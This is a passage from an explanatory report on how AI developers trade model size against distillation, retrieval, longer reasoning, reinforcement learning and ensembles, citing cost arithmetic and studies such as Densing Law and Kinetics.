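Training pushes each word's score up or down in proportion to the gap between the student's probability and the target. If the next word in the passage happens to be "tea", ordinary training pushes "coffee" down harder than "soup", even though "coffee" is the more sensible guess. Distillation hardly changes the score for "coffee" and pushes "soup" down three times as hard as it pushes "coffee". Ordinary training would need many passages about drinks to reach similar probabilities, but the teacher provides this information in one.

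The quantity that training minimizes is

distillation loss = −Σ q(a) × log p(a), summed over every token a in the vocabulary

where q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. Developers often combine this with the ordinary loss, so that the student learns from both the teacher and the real text.

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 2 bytes per probability, the teacher's probabilities take up 256 KB for each token of text, or 256 petabytes for a trillion tokens. Developers therefore run the teacher alongside the student, or save only the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

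To match probabilities, the developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, and the two models need a shared vocabulary. A developer who can only read another model's replies can train on generated text instead. The teacher writes answers, often with its reasoning, and the developer discards those that fail some check. The student then trains on the rest as ordinary text. In the example, the teacher would write "tea" about seven times in ten and "coffee" about one time in four, so the student gets the same information on average but needs many samples. In a third version, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token, which teaches the student what to do after its own mistakes.

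There is some evidence that developers train on text from other companies' models. Li compared the wrong answers that models gave to his most obscure questions. Independently trained models almost never give the same wrong answer. But on questions that both models got wrong, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same answer as each of four other companies' models 36% to 50% of the time. Li considers this consistent with heavy training on other models' outputs, though such comparisons often include few shared questions.

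### When distillation is worth its cost

Distillation uses extra compute because the teacher has to process all the text that the student learns from. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, compared it with ordinary training at equal total compute. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. A simplified version of their cost formula is

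6 × student size × student tokens + 2 × teacher size × student tokens + 6 × teacher size × teacher tokens

The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to run the teacher on the student's text, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher.

Suppose a developer already has a dense teacher with 70 billion parameters and wants to train an 8-billion-parameter student on 1 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, but running the teacher on those tokens takes 1.4 × 10²³, nearly three times as much. With the same total compute, the developer could train the student without a teacher on 3.9 trillion tokens, so distillation is worthwhile only if it improves the student more than 2.9 trillion extra tokens of text would.

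Busbridge and colleagues found that the better choice depends on what else the teacher is for:

- If the developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training gives a better student.
- If the teacher already exists, or will have other uses, distillation can give a better student up to a certain budget. This threshold is higher for larger students.
- With enough text and compute, ordinary training matches or beats distillation, even if the teacher costs nothing.

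So distillation gets a small model to a given quality sooner, but it doesn't raise the limit on what a model of that size can learn. These results are about loss on English web text, and a student that learns from worked solutions to hard problems might improve in ways this loss doesn't measure.

In distillation, a better teacher can also produce a worse student. As teachers improved, their predictions became harder for students to imitate, and past a certain point the student's loss rose. The teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's loss. When the developer's budget had to cover both training and running the teacher, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student.

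*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) tested 24 teachers on students that all had 1.7 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens. It didn't count the teacher's compute, so its results show how much a teacher helps but not whether the help justifies that compute. The table gives the student's relative improvement over ordinary training for teachers trained on 300 billion tokens.

| Teacher's parameters | Better prediction of similar text | Better test accuracy |
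|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| 8 billion | 4.0% | 2.8% |

The accuracy gains are small. The student averaged about 40% without a teacher, so a relative gain of 4.3% is less than 2 percentage points. Lu and Liu also tried six mixtures of the two losses and reported whichever did best on each measure, which makes small gains look more reliable than they are.

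The prediction results are steadier and agree with those of Busbridge and colleagues. Three teachers that predicted text about equally well improved the student's predictions by 3.0% to 3.3%, despite having 1.7 billion, 3.8 billion and 8 billion parameters. Even a teacher that differed from the student only in its random starting point improved them by 1.0%.

A developer can spread the cost of training a very large model over several students distilled from it, which is one reason to train models that are too expensive to serve widely. But neither study suggests that a good small model needs a very large teacher, at least at these sizes.

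### The Densing Law

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how quickly developers are getting more capability out of each parameter. They define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test scores. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model therefore has a density of 3.

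Xiao and colleagues calculated effective size in three steps:

1. They trained six small reference models on different amounts of text and fitted a formula that predicts the loss on correct test answers from model size and training tokens.
2. Most of these models were too weak to do better than guessing, so the team used stronger models to fit a second curve, from loss to test score.
3. For any other model, they worked backwards from its score to a loss, and from the loss to the size a reference model would need if it trained on 1 trillion tokens.

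Xiao and colleagues applied the method to 29 open base models, which developers have not yet tuned to follow instructions. They tested the models on MMLU, logic problems, mathematics problems and two sets of programming tasks. Density rose from below 0.1 for Llama 1, released in February 2023, to about 3 for Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3 4B. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The later journal version covers 51 open models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, a developer could match a model from a year earlier with less than a tenth of its parameters.

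The measurement depends on extrapolating far beyond the reference models, the largest of which had 0.8 billion parameters and trained on about 50 billion tokens. A density of 3 gives Gemma 2 9B an effective size of about 27 billion parameters, over 30 times the size of the largest reference model. The formula also assumes 20 times as much training text as any reference model used.

Overtraining also raises a model's measured density, because the reference models are always trained on 1 trillion tokens. In the example at the start of this section, extra text made an 8-billion-parameter model as good as one with 23 billion, which is a nearly threefold gain in density with no new methods. Overtraining could therefore explain a factor of three in the thirtyfold rise since Llama 1. Better data and training methods probably explain much of the rest, but test questions leaking into the training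 text might too. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers optimize their models for these tests and that this inflates the scores.

Distillation doesn't seem to be driving the trend. Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models, made by distillation or by removing parts of a larger model, with their originals. Only Gemma 2 9B had a higher density than its original. They suspect the others weren't trained enough.

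Even if the doubling time is right, frontier models need not shrink. The trend follows the densest model at each date, and those models are small. Llama 3.1 405B was one of the best open models of 2024 but far from the densest. A developer who finds a way to get more from each parameter can use it to sell a better large model instead of a smaller model of the same quality.

### How many facts a 10-billion-parameter model can hold

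Better training can make a model reason better without making it bigger, but facts take up space in its parameters. Li's size estimates rely on two figures for how much a parameter can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (a different Li) got 2 bits per parameter by training models on artificial facts, and Morris and colleagues got 3.6 bits with another method. A model with 10 billion parameters could therefore hold between 20 and 36 billion bits, or 2.5 to 4.5 GB.

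| Kind of fact | Bits needed | Facts at 2 bits per parameter | Facts at 3.6 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A founding year, from 500 plausible years | 9 | 2.2 billion | 4.0 billion |
| One name from a list of a million | 20 | 1.0 billion | 1.8 billion |

These are upper limits. If grammar, vocabulary and skills took up nine tenths of the capacity, the model could hold 100 to 180 million facts of the second kind. The nine tenths is only an illustration, since nobody has measured what share of their capacity large models use for facts.

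In practice, models also store less than the limit, because they rarely memorize something they have seen only once or twice. Another team that Li cites estimated that memorizing every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. It also found that the number of facts a model can memorize grows in proportion to its size, so a 10-billion-parameter model would memorize about 1% of Wikidata.

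Better training can't raise the limit much either, because a parameter stored in 4 bits, like those in Kimi K3's experts, can't hold more than 4 bits of information.

Small models know common facts and miss rarer ones. A tenfold increase in parameters adds about 7 percentage points to the score on the easiest of Li's seven levels and about 30 on the fourth. Whether a model knows a fact depends more on how often texts state that exact fact than on how famous the subject is. For the most prominent institutions and places in Li's sample, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%, presumably because most texts that mention a famous bridge don't say when it opened.

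### Recall hardly improves with release date

If the Densing Law applied to facts, a new model should recall more than an older one of the same size. Li tested this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. He fitted the formula

score = constant + b₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + b₂ × months since January 2024

so that b₂ measures the monthly improvement at a fixed size. In this fit, doubling a model's size is worth about 4.5 points, so if effective size doubled every 3.5 months, scores should rise by about 1.3 points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so it was too small to distinguish from zero.

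The result rules out anything close to the Densing Law's rate, but there may still have been some improvement. At the top of the interval, effective memory would double about every 14 months, which would be important over several years.

Li also fitted the same formula to scores that developers had published for four other tests:

| Test | What it mainly measures | Models | Monthly gain at fixed size |
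|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | Knowledge and reasoning | 30 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 25 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 30 | 1.99 points |

Models of a given size have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. Ten models are too few to conclude much from SimpleQA alone, but its result agrees with that of Li's larger test.

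The two outside researchers who found the errors in the first version of Li's paper also checked the finding about release dates, and it held up. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, left out reasoning versions, removed the models that had set the difficulty levels, and tried both ways of handling negative scores. The monthly change always stayed within 0.4 points of zero. Scores still rose with model size after their corrections.

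The first version of the test also showed no improvement over time, even though its penalty for wrong answers favored models that decline to answer. Refusals could in principle hide an improvement, but this result is evidence against that.

Li shows that the Densing Law doesn't apply to obscure facts, but he goes too far in calling this result a falsification of the law. Xiao and colleagues measured mostly reasoning and programming, and Li's own table shows rapid gains on such tests.

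### Looking facts up

A small model can make up for limited memory with retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in a document collection or on the web and adds them to the prompt. Mallen and colleagues found that models are unreliable at recalling less popular facts and that retrieval succeeds on these facts. Those are the facts that small models are most likely to lack.

Searching gives a model more text to read, but models read faster than they write. Suppose a dense 10-billion-parameter model reads 5,000 tokens of search results and writes a 500-token answer. This takes 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations by the rule of 2 operations per parameter per token. A dense 100-billion-parameter model that writes 500 tokens from memory takes about the same number, but it needs ten times as much storage and does all its work in the slower writing stage.

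For retrieval to work, the model has to search when it doesn't know something instead of guessing. When Google's smaller Gemma models failed to answer one of Li's harder questions correctly, they gave a wrong answer 89% to 97% of the time instead of declining. For the mini and nano versions of GPT-5, the figure was 3% to 4%. So a small model can learn to decline when it doesn't know the answer, though it may also decline when it does.

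Search can't as easily replace knowledge that a model needs to work out what to search for. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease can look it up once someone names it, but may not otherwise connect a patient's symptoms with it. A model with the same gap might search for each symptom separately and miss the connection. Problems that combine dozens of facts also take many searches, and each one adds delay and another chance of finding a bad source.

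Retrieval therefore probably replaces much of a large model's memory when a question is isolated and has a clear published answer, and less of it in research or diagnosis. None of the studies above compares a small model that can search with a large one that can't, so it's unclear how much smaller a model can be if it has retrieval.

### Cheaper models that rival expensive ones

Among closed models from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol rivals the more expensive GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rivals the more expensive Claude Fable 5.1. Neither company has published the size of any of these models, so it is unclear whether either pair is another case of a smaller model catching up with a larger one.

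Price is weak evidence of size because many other things affect it. Xiao and colleagues found that the lowest price of a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024, a factor of 267. Their doubling time implies that the necessary model size fell by a factor of only about 67 over the same 20 months. They attribute the difference to better serving software.

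A company can also charge more for the same model by using more computation on each answer. OpenAI's Pro versions cost more than the standard ones, but GPT-5 Pro scored only 1.2 points higher than GPT-5 on Li's quiz. When both answered an obscure question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, which suggests that they have the same parameters.

Recall of obscure facts would be a better guide than price to the relative sizes of the models in the 2026 pairs. If GPT-6.1 Sol matched Astra at mathematics but recalled far fewer obscure facts, with search switched off and similar refusal rates, Sol would probably be the smaller model. If Sol recalled just as many, its lower price would more likely come from cheaper serving, fewer active parameters or a smaller profit margin.

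## Longer reasoning in place of more parameters

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it to do this with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Each extra token involves another pass through all the model's layers, and each pass can build on the tokens already written. A smaller model can therefore make up for some of its missing parameters by generating more tokens before it answers.

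### The arithmetic of the trade

By the rule of 2 operations per active parameter per token, the computation needed to write an answer is

compute per answer ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens generated

A dense 100-billion-parameter model uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens. A dense 20-billion-parameter model can write 5,000 tokens with the same number of operations, but it has to write them one after another. If both models write 50 tokens per second, the larger one finishes in 20 seconds and the smaller one in 100. The smaller model would have to write 250 tokens per second to finish in 20 seconds. Erdil estimates that a dense model's top speed falls with the square root of its size, so the smaller model could write only about 112 tokens per second and would finish in about 45 seconds.

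Running several shorter attempts in parallel and taking a vote on the answer reduces the delay. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* that a 32-billion-parameter model reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster this way than with one long chain of reasoning, though it used more tokens.

### The 2024 comparison with a larger model

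A month before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measured how far extra computation at answering time could replace parameters. The paper compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters, using 500 high-school competition problems from a test called MATH. In one set-up, the smaller model revised its own answers several times. In the other, it searched among possible solutions with the help of a verifier, a second model that scores each step. The larger model answered each problem once.

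Both models had the same total budget for training and use. The larger one costs 14 times as much to train and to run, so the smaller one can spend the savings from both on its answers. If R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number of training tokens, the smaller model can use

14 + 3 × 13 ÷ R

times its normal compute on each answer. Snell and colleagues tried three values of R. At 0.16, the formula gives the smaller model about 258 times its normal compute per answer. At 0.79 it gives about 63 times, and at 22 only about 16 times. A heavily used model has little training cost to save per answer, so the smaller model gets less extra thinking.

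The team sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty according to how often the smaller model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On easy and medium problems, extra computation often beat the larger model, especially when R was low. On the hardest problems it helped very little, and the larger model was a better use of the computation. Extra attempts and revisions seem to help when a model already has some chance of success.

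The experiment was slightly unfair to both sides. The larger model couldn't use extra computation, while the smaller model's strategy depended on an estimate of each problem's difficulty, and the computation needed to make that estimate wasn't counted. The models also predate the reinforcement learning now used to train models to reason at length, so the result is weak evidence of where the limit lies today.

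### Different sizes at equal budgets

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model outscored a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH problems, and that a 7-billion-parameter model outscored o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The small models used a scoring model to search among candidate solutions, and the best search method depended heavily on the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem. This is good evidence that search helps in mathematics, but much weaker evidence about tasks where nothing can reliably score the steps.

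Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, compared model sizes more carefully at equal inference budgets. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters on AIME24, a harder mathematics competition, and stopped the reasoning at various lengths to see which model was most accurate for each budget. When they counted only arithmetic, as earlier studies had, every size was the best choice over some range of budgets. When they also counted reading the KV cache, small models lost most of their advantage. The 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4-billion and 8-billion ones even at accuracies below 40%. Only the 14-billion and 32-billion models gained from writing more than 10,000 tokens.

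Small models do badly on this measure because their caches are large for their size. For a text of 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 GB of cache and Qwen3-32B needs 8 GB. The smaller model could write about 53 tokens for each one the larger model writes if arithmetic were the only limit, but only 2.3 if the only limit were reading a cache of that length. Total cache reads also grow with the square of the answer's length, so doubling the length of a long chain of reasoning roughly quadruples them.

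Sadhukhan and colleagues recommend adding parameters up to about 14 billion, then using longer reasoning or more attempts. The threshold was 7 billion for a family of Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) examines how to divide a fixed amount of memory between weights and reasoning, and puts the threshold at around 8 billion. More efficient attention would also change the threshold. Sadhukhan and colleagues propose sparse attention, in which each new token reads only part of the cache. Linear attention of the kind in Kimi K3 also makes long texts more efficient to process.

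*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* points the other way, towards smaller, heavily overtrained models. There are several reasons for the disagreement:

- It counts only arithmetic, while *Kinetics* includes memory traffic.
- It lets the developer train the small model for longer, while *Kinetics* compares models as their developer released them.
- Its 106 models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and its eight tests were simple enough for models of that size.
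- It counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct, which assumes that someone can pick out the correct one.

For frontier models, *Kinetics* is probably the better guide to serving costs, because long reasoning and heavy cache traffic are normal for them. But it can't show what would have happened if the small models had been trained for longer.

#### Do larger models gain more from thinking?

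Erdil argued in December 2024 that longer reasoning can favor both smaller and larger models. When a model writes ten hidden tokens for every one the user sees, fast generation becomes much more valuable, which gave OpenAI and others a reason to shrink their models. But he expected a large model to outperform a small one with the same inference budget if that budget keeps rising. The small model might fail to stay coherent over long texts or to recognize the patterns that hard problems require.

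*Kinetics* fits this argument well, since its smallest models stopped benefiting from longer reasoning first. So do Snell and colleagues' results on the hardest problems. But this evidence doesn't support scaling to a trillion parameters. Above 14 billion parameters, *Kinetics* recommends lengthening reasoning before enlarging the model, and its largest model has only 32 billion. None of these studies makes the comparison that matters for the frontier, such as a 200-billion-parameter reasoning model against a 2-trillion-parameter one on the same budget.

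### Reinforcement learning and the size of the model

During reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its own training material. In a common method called GRPO, it writes a group of attempts at each problem. The training program scores each attempt, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, the correct ones get about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the others less likely.

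This requires the model to generate a lot of text. With 1,000 problems, 16 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, a single update of the model takes 160 million tokens. More chips can run more attempts at once, but the model still has to generate each attempt token by token. At 50 tokens per second, an attempt takes 200 seconds, and a thousand updates in a row take more than two days. At 10 tokens per second, they take nearly 12 days. Developers can overlap generation with training. In the recipe from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the model learns from attempts by versions up to 8 updates old, so generation doesn't have to stop for each update. Even so, a small, fast model lets a developer complete more training and try more recipes in the same time.

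A stronger model, however, learns more from each attempt. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has only a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, compared with 81% for a model with a 10% chance. The weaker model therefore wastes most of the computation it spends on hard problems, where it has the most to learn.

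Experiments suggest that this second effect is large. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Larger models generally did better for the same reinforcement learning compute, and also for the same number of problems. The team fitted the error rate L to the compute C with

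log L = −k × log C + a constant

where a higher k means that the model improves faster. They found that k rises with the parameter count N as

k = K ÷ (1 + N₀/N)

This curve flattens out. A model of size N₀ learns at half the maximum rate K, and one four times as large learns at 80% of that maximum. In practice, the gains became small beyond 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one at first because it could complete more updates. The formula also fitted Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. However, the training hardly improved performance in programming or science, and it made the larger models worse at a logic puzzle.

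*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* compares a dense 8-billion-parameter model with Llama 4 Scout, an MoE model with 17 billion active parameters. Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its fitted performance ceiling was much higher. Raising the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens also raised the ceiling. It slowed progress early on but led to a better final model.

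Neither comparison includes the cost of pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which the model learns from ordinary text. A developer who already has a large pretrained model has good reason to use it for reinforcement learning, but deciding how large a model to pretrain is harder, because a larger model also slows every experiment. OpenAI seems to have faced roughly this choice in 2025.

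### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a model that answers without a separate reasoning stage. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet" but gives no parameter count. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes an OpenAI researcher calling it "(probably) the largest model in the world". In Willison's test, one short request took 112 seconds. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company trained the model across several clusters of chips because no single cluster had enough compute.

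OpenAI published these scores beside those of GPT-4o and o3-mini, a cheaper model that does reason before answering:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |
| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME '24 (mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (programming) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

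GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, so scaling up had worked. But o3-mini was far better than GPT-4.5 at competition mathematics, even though it recalled far fewer facts. Small open models show the same split between reasoning and recall. In programming, GPT-4.5 and o3-mini were each well ahead on one of the two tests.

The price made the comparison worse. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which were 30 and 15 times the prices of GPT-4o, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "giant" and "expensive" and said the company was out of GPUs, according to Quartz. OpenAI said at launch that it might not keep offering GPT-4.5 through its API, which lets other software use its models, and later withdrew the model. For most purposes, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* recommends GPT-4.1 or the reasoning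 model o3, which both cost $2 per million input tokens.

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 at least as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would predict, according to *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a newsletter post by tmychow. The post uses the eight text-only Llama 3 models of 2024 to estimate how much benchmark scores should rise with pretraining compute. It disputes the common view that GPT-4.5 proved larger models had stopped producing worthwhile gains. GPT-4.5's problem was that other methods gave larger gains for less money. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster.

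#### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Every earlier GPT had used more than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to the cost of post-training, the stages after pretraining, which include reinforcement learning.

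Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute then became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. At a ratio of 100 to 1, tripling post-training raises total compute by 2%, while tripling pretraining nearly triples it. Epoch AI also estimates that the new post-training methods could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. For example, $2 million of improved post-training on top of a $20 million pretraining run would match the older approach with $200 million of pretraining. Epoch AI treats the factor of ten as rough because it comes from limited data and varies between tests.

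This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, the methods needed many experiments, which take longer on a larger model, and more training problems than OpenAI had at the time. Competition, especially from Anthropic in coding, left little time to run the experiments or gather the problems. Lower serving costs may also have favored a smaller model, but Epoch AI is unsure how much they mattered, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a cheaper one.

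This account is an outside reconstruction, because OpenAI hasn't published the size or training compute of either model. It is plausible, and it implies that the smaller model's advantage was temporary. Once post-training uses as much compute as pretraining, tripling it doubles the total. Epoch AI expected developers to reach roughly that point within about a year, after which they would have to increase total training compute again.

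### Who pays for the extra tokens

Reasoning adds to the cost of every answer, whereas a developer pays for training once. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), hidden reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of the inference cost in tests with reasoning switched on. At that share, an answer costs about 19 times as much as the prompt and visible reply alone.

Some of this spending on reasoning improves results very little. *ReasonLab* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found that switching reasoning on raised scores by 12.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the reasoning limit eightfold, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, added between 0.5 and 2.1 points across four model families. The models rarely came close to the higher limit, so the small gains mainly show that these questions needed little reasoning. They are weak evidence about what longer reasoning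 can do on hard problems.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that the well-known charts of AI progress leave out this cost. The research organization METR had shown that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was growing exponentially, but not what completing them cost. Ord thinks the cost may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks, according to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, which introduces a set of his essays. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) distinguishes the computation a company uses to answer customers from the computation it uses for reasoning inside its own training programme. Only the computation for customers recurs with every use. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he predicted that higher running costs would make access to the best models more unequal.

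Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) divides Ord's argument into two parts. The first is that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well, so users have to pay for those outputs to get the benefit. The second is that reinforcement learning is inefficient, needing about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference.

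The figure of 10,000 comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics test, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord treats the second slope as half the first, so matching the gain from inference takes 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more reinforcement learning. The estimate is sensitive to rounding, and the scores above give about 4,000 instead.

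Epoch AI accepts that running costs matter and that reinforcement learning works largely through longer outputs, but it disputes both conclusions. OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, and a few points read from the charts can't give a precise estimate. Better training methods can also change the slope considerably. In comparable tests, models trained with the recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* improved more than twice as fast as those trained with GRPO, though the tests used far less compute than OpenAI did.

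Epoch AI's main reply is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at about a third of the cost. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold in a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range. If costs fell tenfold each year, a $50,000 task would cost $500 two years later.

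The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ord is mostly concerned with the newest abilities, which stay expensive if each new model needs more tokens than the last, whereas Epoch AI shows that existing abilities get cheaper over time. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, addresses Ord's question more directly. It compared the AI's cost on each task with a human's and found that the ratio hadn't risen from one frontier model to the next. Even when Redwood capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled about every three months. This is strong evidence against the claim that progress had depended on spending ever more relative to human labour, though a longer task can still cost more in total.

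Epoch AI warns that its trend could slow, because models below a certain size probably can't act as capable general agents, however well developers distil them. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so the real fall in cost may be smaller than measured.

The FrontierMath example also shows that savings don't have to come from smaller models. GPT-5.2 used about a ninth as many tokens as o4-mini but cost a third as much, so each of its tokens cost nearly three times as much. OpenAI hasn't published either model's parameter count, but if GPT-5.2 is larger, more parameters replaced longer reasoning in this case. Epoch AI notes that models are rapidly getting better at solving problems in a single pass, without writing anything down, and that this improvement may depend on larger models.

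## Ensembles and systems of several models

Long reasoning puts extra computation into one chain of text. Developers can also use that computation to generate several answers to the same question or to run several models. Such systems can improve results without making any single model larger, though some need far more parameters in memory than a single model.

### Four designs and what they cost

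A system can run one model several times on the same request, then take a vote or use a checker to pick an answer. It can also send the request to different models and combine their outputs. A model router chooses one whole model for each request, so that easy questions go to a cheap one. In a multi-agent system, several agents (models that take actions and use tools) divide a task and exchange messages. An ensemble combines complete answers, so a mixture-of-experts model is not an ensemble, because its experts can't answer on their own.

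| Design | Time to answer | Computation | Parameters in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples from one model | The slowest sample, plus selection | One full answer per sample | One model, plus the checker if it is a model |
| Combined outputs of different models | The slowest model, plus combining | Sum over all the models | All the models |
| Model router | A short routing step, plus the chosen model | One answer from the chosen model | All the models it can choose |
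| Agents that divide a task | Shorter if the parts are independent, longer if agents wait for each other | Usually more than one agent uses | One model, if all the agents run it |

Generating several samples together can cost less than generating them separately, because they share each reading of the weights. By the earlier calculation for Kimi K3, a million output tokens cost $8.75 when the server writes one reply at a time and $3.91 when it writes 16 at once. Sixteen samples for a lone user therefore cost about 7 times as much as one. On a busy server with a full batch, they cost 16 times as much.

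### What a vote can gain

Suppose five models answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

There are 10 ways for exactly three of five models to be right, and 5 ways for exactly four to be right. If each model is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of five is right about 84% of the time, and a vote of 25 would be right 98% of the time. If each model were right only 40% of the time, a vote of five would be right 32% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy when each model is wrong more often than right.

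Real models make many of the same mistakes. If k models have errors with variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k)

The formula, ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k, comes from adding k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by k². Adding models shrinks only the second term, so ρσ² remains however many models there are.

This can also be expressed as the number of independent voters the panel is worth. *Odds Law* (2026) gives that number as k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ), which can never exceed 1/ρ.

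| Models in the panel | Independent (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 25 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.6 |

*Effective number of independent voters*

The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, which isn't quite the same as accuracy. *Odds Law* points out that a correlated panel still converges on the truth if most of its members lean the right way on every question. Voting can't help on questions where most members lean the wrong way.

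This matters most when all the votes come from one model. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 60% of yes-or-no questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 70%, as in the first example. A vote of five samples raises this to 72%, but a vote of 25 lowers it to 66%. With unlimited samples it falls to 60%, because the vote is always right on the first group and always wrong on the second. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit the modal ceiling, because a vote can only return the model's most common answer. On questions with many possible answers, the most common answer can be right even if the model gives it less than half the time.

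Repeated runs of the same model may also barely differ. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where language models stood in for individual voters, Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for over 99% of the people it represented. Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Five runs represented the worst-served group of voters no better than one run did.

### Different models, similar mistakes

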